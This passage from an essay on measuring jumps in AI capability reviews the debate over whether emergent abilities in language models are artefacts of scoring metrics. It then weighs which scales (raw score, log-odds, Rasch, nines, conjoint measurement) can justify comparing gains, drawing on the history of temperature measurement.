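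Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules had produced most of these jumps. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer exactly matches the correct one. Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For long answers, this probability rises slowly when p is low and steeply when p is near 1. With L = 30, its slope at p = 0.98 is about 360 times its slope at p = 0.80.

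The table shows this effect for four models released a year apart. The last row gives the answer length at which each model would be right half the time, which is ln 0.5 divided by ln p.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | D of last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | −0.6 years |
| Exact match, 30 tokens | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 55% | 2.1 years |
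| Length at 50% success (tokens) | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 34.3 | 3.0 years |

Gains in per-token accuracy are slowing, while the other two measures are rising sharply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the last row's calculation to tasks with many steps and finds that the length of task a model can complete grows sharply once single-step accuracy passes about 80%. It also finds that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, so the formula is a simplification.

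If we take the logarithm of the exact-match rate, the answer length L only rescales ln p linearly, because ln(p^L) = L ln p. D is therefore the same for answers of one token or a thousand.

Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with the finding that a model's loss per token, which is −ln p in their simple case, tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If a model with N parameters has loss (N/c)^α, with α negative, then its probability of an exact match on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L·(N/c)^α). For long answers, this probability stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

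The researchers tested the idea on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores rose sharply only at the larger model sizes. The same outputs gave a smooth curve when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that every model did better than chance even on exact match. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with a true exact-match rate of 0.12% has about an 89% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

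Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. To find possible cases of emergence, they used a score from earlier work that divides the full range of a model family's results by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible cases. In a separate list that a researcher had compiled by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of claimed cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% would mean more if we knew what share of all the results used those two metrics. The emergence score itself also depends on the scale. For the invented series 1, 2, 4, 8 and 60, it is 18.7 on raw scores, 5.9 on logarithms and 4 on ranks.

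"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available, had shown emergence under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. As small networks that compress and rebuild photographs got larger, their average error fell steadily. But when the researchers counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits and models that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when they had to get a whole set of images right to earn any credit.

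Schaeffer and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than their paper's title may suggest. They wrote that they were questioning previously claimed emergent abilities, and that language models might still have such abilities. They also warned about multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around ten model families, some combinations will look abrupt by chance.

### Rescoring the same answers can change the measure

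Some of these tests put the same data on a different scale, but others replaced the measure. As before, a test changes only the scale if the new score can be calculated from the old score alone.

| Change | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of one correct answer to its probability | Re-expression | Each determines the other |
| Per-token accuracy to exact match, if errors are independent and equally likely | Re-expression | The new score is p^L |
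| Accuracy on single digits to accuracy on random sets of K digits | Re-expression | The new score is the old one to the power K |
| Edit distance to exact match, on real answers | Replacement | The result depends on how errors cluster |
| Average image error to share of images below a cut-off | Replacement | The result depends on how errors vary between images |
| Brier score to multiple-choice grade | Replacement | Probabilities affect the two scores differently |
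| Adding test questions | Neither | The metric is the same, with less noise |

For example, suppose two models each answer 100 questions with five-digit answers, and each gets 100 digits wrong in total. One makes a single mistake in every answer, so its exact-match score is 0%. The other gets 20 answers completely wrong and the rest completely right, so its score is 80%. Their edit distances are equal, so no formula can calculate the exact-match score from edit distance alone.

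A smooth edit distance therefore does not by itself prove that a jump in exact match came only from the choice of scale. The GPT-3 tests provide better evidence, because exact match fell by roughly a constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L predicts. For those tasks, p^L seems to be a good approximation of how exact match changed.

Multiple-choice questions fit that simple picture less well. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of scores step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-likelihoods into probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because they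 depend only on order, which the conversion preserves. Comparing the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong options then reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

The score became harder to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 30% gets the question wrong if another option has 35%, while a model that gives it only 20% can be right if every other option has less. Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost predictability. Continuous metrics therefore do not always make scores predictable, even though using one had worked for LaMDA.

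Converting log-likelihood to probability normally changes only the scale. But if researchers convert before averaging across many questions, they replace the original measure with a different one, as with the two-benchmark averages earlier.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, defended exact match in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He pointed out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he argued that giving it partial credit would not help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He thought a smoother metric would be valuable if it let researchers predict the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

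This is a reasonable defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, and it is compatible with the p^L argument. If a program needs a 30-token answer to be perfect, raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 98% takes it from almost never working to working about half the time. The user experiences a jump, though the underlying improvement may be gradual.

Wei also gave cases that the p^L argument does not cover. On a task of transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the models' loss itself had a large kink. On another task, several metrics that give partial credit all rose sharply at the same model size. Wei also redrew one chart with model size on a linear axis, because some critics had blamed the logarithmic axis for the apparent jumps. The new chart still showed a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

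Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported further evidence for thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. They then compared performance on 12 datasets with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each token on average. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems, performance stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

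The threshold on the exam questions remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. So the models could have improved their scores by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning any of the right ones.

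No monotone transformation can remove a threshold like this, because models that all score 25% despite having different losses will also share a single score on any other scale. Only a different measure could reveal hidden progress among them. But Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the threshold marks a change of slope and not necessarily a jump. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

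Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a continuous variant of the Brier score. The curve for a set of questions about Persian became smooth, but scores on MMLU (a large collection of exam questions) and an arithmetic test still rose sharply. They then sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hardest questions at first fell, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving.

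One hard question asked which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models tended to overlook the "doesn't" and gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast the later rise from smaller models alone, and their method did better than a standard S-shaped curve. This partly meets Wei's demand for a smooth measure that predicts the important measure. But they chose the shapes of their fitted curves after seeing the pattern, so the forecast was not fully blind.

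### Work from 2025 and 2026

By November 2026 the field had moved away from both original positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable leaps in capability are. Its example was that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a change in how people used the models, so rescaling the scores would not explain it.

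Much of the newer work argues that a smooth average can hide abrupt learning, the reverse of the 2023 mirage argument that an abrupt score could hide smooth learning. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separated a model's overall loss into its losses on individual examples and found many sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this on a much larger scale, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The drop came at different times for different tokens, with many early in training and progressively fewer later. Adding up these drops reproduced the smooth curve of the overall loss.

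A benchmark's overall score can completely hide abrupt jumps on individual questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and each month models go from never answering one more of them correctly to always doing so. Performance on each question jumps abruptly, but the benchmark score rises by exactly one point a month, so its D is always zero.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model. At the same point in training, several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, switched from spreading their attention widely to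 focusing on the relevant tokens.

The models may have been improving during the flat part of those curves, because probability bends upward compared with log-likelihood. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on a chart of probabilities, but on a log scale it is half the distance from 0.01% to certainty. Two other results do not depend on that choice of scale. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version of a model into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the missing ability. On an artificial task, the loss itself had long plateaus and sudden drops. So something about how these models learn does seem to be abrupt, at least for simple skills.

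Chance also affects whether a curve looks smooth or abrupt. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The probability that a run would land in the successful group mostly rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could get a smooth curve or an abrupt one, depending on the seeds.

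The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. Two groups also appeared in a test on a real language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers randomly reinitialized its last layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all runs scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. A monotone transformation of the scores could shrink the gap between the groups but could not move any models into it.

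The newer studies disagree on how much luck matters. Baherwani and colleagues found that different runs learned the same skill at widely different times, whereas Wang and colleagues found that runs learned a given token at about the same time. Model size might explain the difference, since larger models in Baherwani and colleagues' study learned skills earlier and more reliably.

Training a large model is expensive, so companies seldom train the same one many times, and each record in a frontier series usually comes from a single run. For a narrow skill, a lucky run could look like a jump. Luck should matter less for an index that combines many skills, unless those skills all depend on the same ability. Among the 80 retrained models, for example, the low group could not reliably give an answer in multiple-choice form, so those models lost credit in every subject at once.

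## Which scales have a principled justification?

To measure a jump, we have to decide which gains count as equal. For each of six scales, the table shows the benchmark score that a model starting at 1% or at 90% would need to reach to match a rise from 50% to 60%.

| Scale | What equal steps have in common | Equal gain from 1% | Equal gain from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The same number of extra tasks | 11% | 100% |
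| Logarithm | The same percentage growth in tasks solved | 1.2% | 108% (impossible) |
| Log-odds | The same multiplication of the odds of success | 1.5% | 93.1% |
| Probit | The same distance along a bell curve | 1.9% | 93.8% |
| "Nines", −log(1−p) | The same percentage cut in failures | 20.8% | 92.0% |
| Rank among records | One more record | Any new record | Any new record |

The raw score is the right scale if every task is worth the same and nothing outside the benchmark matters. For a company that uses AI to answer customers' emails, raising the share AI answers from 10% to 20% saves as much work as raising it from 80% to 90%. The raw score is a weaker measure of ability, because test designers decide how many easy and hard questions to include. Gregory Lewis also points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a score of zero rarely means complete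 inability, and a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean total mastery.

The logarithm suits quantities that have a true zero and grow by a constant percentage. The number of correct answers doesn't have a true zero in this sense, because getting no answers right doesn't necessarily mean having no ability. In the invented series of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 60 correct answers out of 100, the last record has a D of 1.9 years on a log scale and 21.3 years on the raw counts. Adding ten questions so easy that every model gets them right changes the counts to 11, 12, 14, 18 and 70. This raises D to 7.3 years on the log scale but leaves it unchanged on the raw counts.

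Percentiles and ranks give a position in a group. That may be all an employer needs to choose between candidates, but positions don't measure the distances between group members, and the group can change. Lewis notes that a company could split one big upgrade into a hundred small releases, and an index based on rank would then show a burst of progress.

Log-odds, the probit and nines each rest on an argument about how success comes about.

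### Gains that count the same against every opponent

The best argument for log-odds comes from games. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength s, and player A beats player B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). The odds of A winning are s_A/s_B, so doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Elo ratings, the standard in chess, are logarithms of these strengths, scaled so that gaining 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Gaining 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.78, which raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, from 10% to 16.5% against a much stronger one, and from 90% to 94% against a much weaker one.

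The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, applies the same equation to tests, with questions in place of opponents. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a test-taker has ability a and a question has difficulty d, the chance of a correct answer is

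p = e^(a−d) / (1 + e^(a−d))

The chance of a wrong answer is 1/(1 + e^(a−d)). Dividing the first by the second gives odds of e^(a−d), and so

ln(p/(1−p)) = a − d

If ability a rises by g, the log-odds of a correct answer to a question of difficulty d go from a − d to a + g − d, a change of g however hard the question is. The gap between two test-takers' log-odds is likewise a₁ − a₂ on every question, because d cancels. Rasch called this property "specific objectivity", since it lets us compare two test-takers regardless of which questions they answered.

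Whether a particular test behaves this way is an empirical question. Suppose an older AI model answers three questions correctly 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a newer one scores 50% on the first. Its odds on that question have risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. The Rasch model then predicts 80% on the second question and 94.1% on the third. If the newer model actually scores 60% on the second, the gain in log-odds isn't the same on every question, and this justification for using log-odds doesn't apply to that test.

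A similar argument supports the probit. If a test-taker's performance is ability plus many small random influences, it follows a bell curve, and a gain in ability moves the probit of the success rate by the same amount on every question. Statisticians call the curve that converts ability minus difficulty into a chance of success the link function. With a bell-curve link, the prediction for the third question above is 95.4%, and few tests could detect the difference between that and 94.1%.

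The two links differ more at the extremes. If A beats B in 95% of games and B beats C in 95%, C should beat A about once in 360 games under the logistic link (used in the Rasch model), but only about once in 2,000 under the bell curve. Chess players play enough games to show which link fits better. According to Lewis, chess ratings moved from the bell curve to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted.

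Even when the fit is perfect, we still have to choose between strengths, which multiply the odds, and ratings, which add to the log-odds. Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year. Its rating rises in a straight line, so D is zero on a linear trend in ratings. But its strength grows by 78% a year, and on a linear trend in strength the third year's gain has a D of 1.3 years. The law of equal effect favours ratings for linear trends, because an extra 100 points changes the log-odds by the same amount against every opponent, while an extra unit of strength raises the odds more against weak opponents than against strong ones. We can use strengths if the trend is exponential, and D is then zero again.

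A bigger limitation is that these units measure winning. In chess, winning is close to what we mean by being good at the game, but even there the match is imperfect. The best engines make clear mistakes so rarely that their games from the normal starting position end in draws, so tournaments use lopsided starting positions to tell them apart. For work, winning matches ability less closely. Lewis argues that a model that beats another at coding contests 99.9% of the time, or about 1,000 to 1, isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

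The law also fails to hold if some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do, because the same gain in ability then changes the log-odds by different amounts on different questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows for such differences, so the simple guarantee does not apply to it.

### Steps that must all succeed

Another reason to prefer some scales is that their values add up over the steps of a long task. If a task has n independent steps that must all succeed, each with probability p, its success rate is p^n, the same formula as p^L for exact-match answers. The logarithm of the success rate is then n·ln p, the sum of the logarithms for the individual steps. The logarithmic scale also has a true zero, because ln p is zero for a step that never fails.

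Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each task takes a person. An agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate.

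The theory predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%, because ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

The best argument for counting nines applies to jobs that a single error would ruin. Each extra nine of per-step reliability, whether from 99% to 99.9% or from 99.9% to 99.99%, lets an agent finish such jobs at about ten times the length with the same overall success rate.

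Toby Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he did so because of a new analysis by Hamilton (2026), who had fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data. On this curve, minus the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to the task length raised to a power k. A constant failure rate means k = 1, but every agent had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6, so the chance of failing in the next minute falls as a task goes on. With k = 0.6, doubling the length of a task takes the success rate from 50% to 35%, compared with 25% under a constant failure rate. The task length for 99% success is about 1/1,200 of the length for 50%, compared with 1/69 under a constant failure rate.

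METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Hamilton objects that the logistic fit predicts almost no errors on short tasks, although real systems keep making some random mistakes. Ord slightly favours the Weibull but regards the 99% lengths as deeply uncertain. So nines have their clearest meaning for very reliable systems, but evidence about AI agents is most limited at that level of reliability.

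The falling failure rate doesn't refute the idea of composition, though, because a mixture of tasks can produce it even if logarithms of success add up perfectly within each kind of task. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It succeeds at 28% of four-hour tasks. Squaring that gives 8% for eight-hour tasks, but the true figure is 13%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on the easier kind. Ord had warned about this effect in 2025.

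### Anchoring a scale to an outcome

Someone who knows what an AI system is for can choose the scale by its results. Suppose a system's success rate per step is 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% in four successive years, and its errors are independent.

| Outcome | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | D of last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step jobs done, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 9,999 | −1.0 years |
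| Jobs of 1,000 steps done without an error | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% | 1.9 years |
| Length of job with 50% success (steps) | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 | 17 years |
| Nines per step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 years |

A help desk that handles one-step requests would hardly notice the last improvement. A firm with a fixed process of 1,000 steps would see it as a breakthrough, but the next nine of reliability would raise its success rate by only another 9 percentage points. For a business that can always sell longer jobs, the last year brought a larger gain than all earlier years combined.

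Lewis draws a similar contrast. An autopilot may be equally useless at every success rate short of near-perfection, while even a low success rate at making scientific breakthroughs could be transformative.

Each of these values of D is correct for its outcome, but none is the size of the jump in capability itself. More general anchors, such as money or human working time, cover more uses but are also affected by factors other than capability. For example, a model's earnings also depend on prices, competitors and how quickly firms adopt it.

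### Scales that even out the noise

Statisticians also rescale percentages to make the standard error nearly the same at different success rates. A model with a true success rate of p, tested on N questions, has a score with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). On 100 questions, that is 5 points if p is 50% but only 1 point if p is 1%. Rescaling by a function f multiplies small errors by the slope of f, so a slope proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)) makes the errors equal. The function arcsin √p has such a slope, 1/(2√(p(1−p))). On the arcsine scale, the standard error is therefore about 1/(2√N), or 0.05 for 100 questions, at nearly any success rate.

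The arcsine scale evens out the noise, which makes it easier to fit lines and compare groups, but the shape of its curve comes entirely from the arithmetic of counting right and wrong answers. The curve would be the same for a spelling test or draws from a bag of coloured marbles, so it contains no information about capability. The invented series that ends at 60% has a D of 8.6 years on this scale, and even noise is no reason to prefer that figure to those from the other scales.

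In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of sensation, proposed using the smallest differences people can notice as units of sensation. If all those differences are equal increments of sensation, sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the dispute over whether sensation can be measured this way lasted nearly a century. An analyst who reads capability off an arcsine scale assumes, as Fechner did for sensation, that the smallest detectable gains on a benchmark are equal increments of capability.

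### Getting intervals from order alone

In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that an interval scale can sometimes be built from rankings. Their theory, conjoint measurement, applies to two factors that jointly produce an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. If the order of the volumes meets certain conditions, we can build scales for temperature and pressure without first having a way to measure volume.

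For AI, the two factors could be the computing power used in training (compute) and the quality of the algorithms. Suppose a company trains nine models, one for each combination, and gets these benchmark scores:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Medium compute | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| High compute | 48 | 55 | 70 |

We use only the order of the scores. Medium compute with algorithm 1 scores higher than low compute with algorithm 2 (25 to 20), so going from low to medium compute is a bigger improvement than going from algorithm 1 to algorithm 2. High compute with algorithm 2 scores higher than medium compute with algorithm 3 (55 to 50), so going from medium to high compute is a bigger improvement than going from algorithm 2 to algorithm 3.

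If the two factors simply add up, going all the way from low to high compute must be worth more than going all the way from algorithm 1 to algorithm 3. High compute with algorithm 1 should then beat low compute with algorithm 3, and it does, by 48 to 45. This condition is called double cancellation, because the two middle levels cancel when we add the inequalities:

- medium + A1 > low + A2
- high + A2 > medium + A3
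- therefore high + A1 > low + A3

If the 48 had been 35, scores would still have risen along every row and column, but no monotone transformation could have made the effects of the two factors additive.

If we give the three compute levels the values 0, 3 and 8 and the three algorithms the values 0, 2 and 6, the nine sums come out in the same order as the nine models' scores. The values 0, 5 and 11.5 for compute and 0, 1 and 7 for algorithms produce the same order. The second step in compute is 1.7 times the first under the original values but 1.3 times under the alternative ones, so nine models narrow down the relative sizes of the intervals without fixing them.

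More levels of each factor narrow the possible scales further. Suppose that switching from an old algorithm to a new one raises the score exactly as much as using ten times the compute, whether the model started with a little compute or a lot. Then all tenfold increases in compute are equal steps on the scale, because each matches the same algorithmic upgrade. If other upgrades trade off against compute just as consistently, the scale is fixed except for its zero and its unit. But if one algorithm is better with little compute and another is better with a lot, no scale makes the effects of algorithm and compute additive.

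The Rasch model has this additive structure, with ability and difficulty as the two factors. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer used two methods to score 490 released prisoners on nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether they had kept a job. The first method used the logistic curve, and the second searched for the order-preserving transformation that came closest to making the effects additive. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.997.

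That strong correlation is encouraging for log-odds, since the second analysis did not assume them. But the analysis compared only eight score levels, and two smooth rising scales often correlate strongly over so few points. Six of the nine items also seemed to change in difficulty depending on who was answering, which the Rasch model doesn't allow.

AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists in running such tests because they can measure a model's success rate on each question directly, by asking the same question a hundred times. The model can start afresh every time. This method doesn't work with people because they remember the question.

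Even a successful test would justify the intervals on the scale from the nine models only as measures of what compute and algorithms contribute to one benchmark. Another benchmark might give different intervals. Lewis similarly argues that a new model that can match an older one with a tenth of the compute wouldn't necessarily be ten times as capable if it used as much compute as the older one.

### Michell's objection

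In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), the psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists assume abilities are quantities, though they have only observed order. He calls this pathological because they neither test the assumption nor acknowledge making it. Theories of learning can sometimes explain why one problem is harder than another, but no theory explains what would make one problem demand exactly twice as much ability as another.

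Michell also does not accept a good statistical fit as evidence, because test builders usually discard the questions that fit badly. Many comparisons also test only order. For example, any ordinal theory would predict that a strong student does better on an easy question than a weak student does on a hard one. Comparing a strong student on a hard question with a weak student on an easy one is informative because the result depends on the sizes of the gaps in ability and difficulty.

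Michell also finds a paradox in how item response models derive intervals. If every test-taker answered all questions up to some level of difficulty correctly and all harder ones wrongly, the results would rank the test-takers perfectly but would not show how far apart they were. The Rasch model can infer distances only because people sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Removing this error would therefore remove the interval scale, whereas in other sciences removing error makes measurements more precise.

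This is close to a practical problem for AI models. Developers can reduce the randomness in a language model's word choice until it gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question. Its success rate on each question is then close to 0% or 100%, so repeated attempts no longer provide information about distances on the scale, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had answered an earlier version of the objection. They agreed that most item response models assume a quantitative ability, but argued that researchers test this assumption whenever they test the whole model. A bad fit might mean that the ability isn't a quantity, that the link function has the wrong shape, or that the answers depend on more than one ability. In their view this is normal, because scientists can never test a hypothesis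 in complete isolation. They also argued that conjoint measurement in its original form can't handle the noise in real answers. Adding chance to conjoint measurement leads to models like Rasch's.

In a rejoinder, Michell wrote that claims to measure abilities then depend entirely on the weakest part of the statistical model, the assumed distribution of the errors. Lewis offers a possible way out of the paradox. A question that an AI model gets right 70% of the time is more informative than one it always gets right, so perfectly sharp questions may measure ability less well. But this explanation works only if the variation comes from the AI model's ability and not from an unrelated disturbance.

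Defenders of the Rasch model make a stronger claim for it than for other item response models. *Scientific Measurement*, a review of Michell's work, argues that Rasch measurement tests whether a single variable dominates the answers, whereas researchers who just add up ratings assume that one does. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, compare its units to those of physics, in which "one more unit is the same amount extra". That holds for the log-odds of answering the test's questions correctly. Michell disputes that it also holds for the ability behind the answers.

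*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* states that data would answer the objection if they satisfied the whole series of cancellation conditions, checked with statistical tests sensitive enough to detect a violation. According to Michell, nobody had yet produced such data for any psychological attribute.

The dispute matters more for measuring jumps than for most uses of tests. A university can choose the best applicants from their order alone, but D depends on the sizes of the gaps, the part of the scale that Michell says is untested.

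### How temperature got its scale

Temperature once had the same problem, and the philosopher Hasok Chang has traced how scientists dealt with it. A thermometer shows the volume of a fluid, so to read temperature from it, we need to know how volume depends on temperature. But we can't check that relationship without already knowing the true temperatures. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement (*Inventing Temperature*, NYU course notes on Chang's book).

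The choice of fluid made a large difference. If scientists mark freezing water as 0 and boiling water as 100 on every thermometer and divide the space between evenly, the thermometers disagree in the middle:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a room warms by 25 degrees an hour on the mercury thermometer, the water thermometer rises by 5 degrees in the first hour and 21 in the second. At the first hour's rate, the second rise would have taken 4.2 hours, so D is 3.2 hours. Neither the mercury thermometer nor the alcohol one shows a jump.

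In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature scale by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up halfway between the two temperatures, and that other proportions should give other known temperatures. At the halfway point, which was 40 on De Luc's scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so mercury seemed the best fluid. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

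In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided these theories by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed, because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers read 354.0°C and 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault showed that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but not that it was correct, since air might still have expanded unevenly. Thermodynamics later provided a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular fluid.

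Regnault's standard would be reasonable for AI indices. Analysts could build two indices of the same type from different sets of questions, line them up with a linear rescaling, and check whether they agree on the sizes of the gaps between models. If they disagree, that type of index can't support a precise D, and even if they agree, they might share the same nonlinear distortion.

The rest of the history of thermometry may be harder to repeat for AI. Lewis notes that thermometer fluids mostly expand at a fairly steady rate, so the early scales were only modestly distorted relative to one another. With AI, one measure can rise in a straight line while another grows exponentially. AI also has few equivalents of the freezing and boiling points of water, which everyone could use to calibrate their instruments.

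### Choosing the scale that makes the trend straight

Without a theory of capability, a forecaster may simply choose the scale on which progress looks steady. If the records used to choose that scale include the suspected jump, the test for a jump is circular. Any rising series can be made straight by rescaling it, so the forecaster's choice of scale would produce a D of zero however AI had progressed.

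AI Impacts avoids this circularity by choosing the scale from earlier records alone, so the next record can fall off the line. The resulting D shows whether the old pattern continued, which is useful to a forecaster. Using D to judge whether capability jumped requires assuming that capability had been growing steadily before. The straight line can't establish that, because the forecaster chose the scale to make it straight.

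Earlier records also give little evidence about which scale to use for higher values. In the invented series, the first four scores rise by equal steps on a log scale and by almost equal steps in log-odds (0.70, 0.71 and 0.74), so they give little reason to choose between the two. Yet the score of 60% has a D of 1.9 years on the log scale and 3.0 in log-odds, because the curves separate at higher scores. The reciprocal-cube scale for naval ships is a more extreme case, since even an infinitely large ship would have been only about 11 years early on it.

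Physicists preferred temperature scales that kept the laws of heat simple. Simplicity justifies those scales better than it justifies a scale that only makes one capability index follow a straight line over time, because a temperature scale has to simplify many laws at once and physicists can check it against experiments that played no part in choosing it.

Forecasters can get a little closer to the physicists' position by choosing a scale that makes one company's series of model scores straight, then applying it to another company's. If both series come out straight, the result is informative, because no scale can straighten two series that bend at different scores. But the check fails if both companies adopted the same new method at about the same score, because a single bend in the scale could then hide both jumps.

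## Do indices built from many benchmarks have real intervals?

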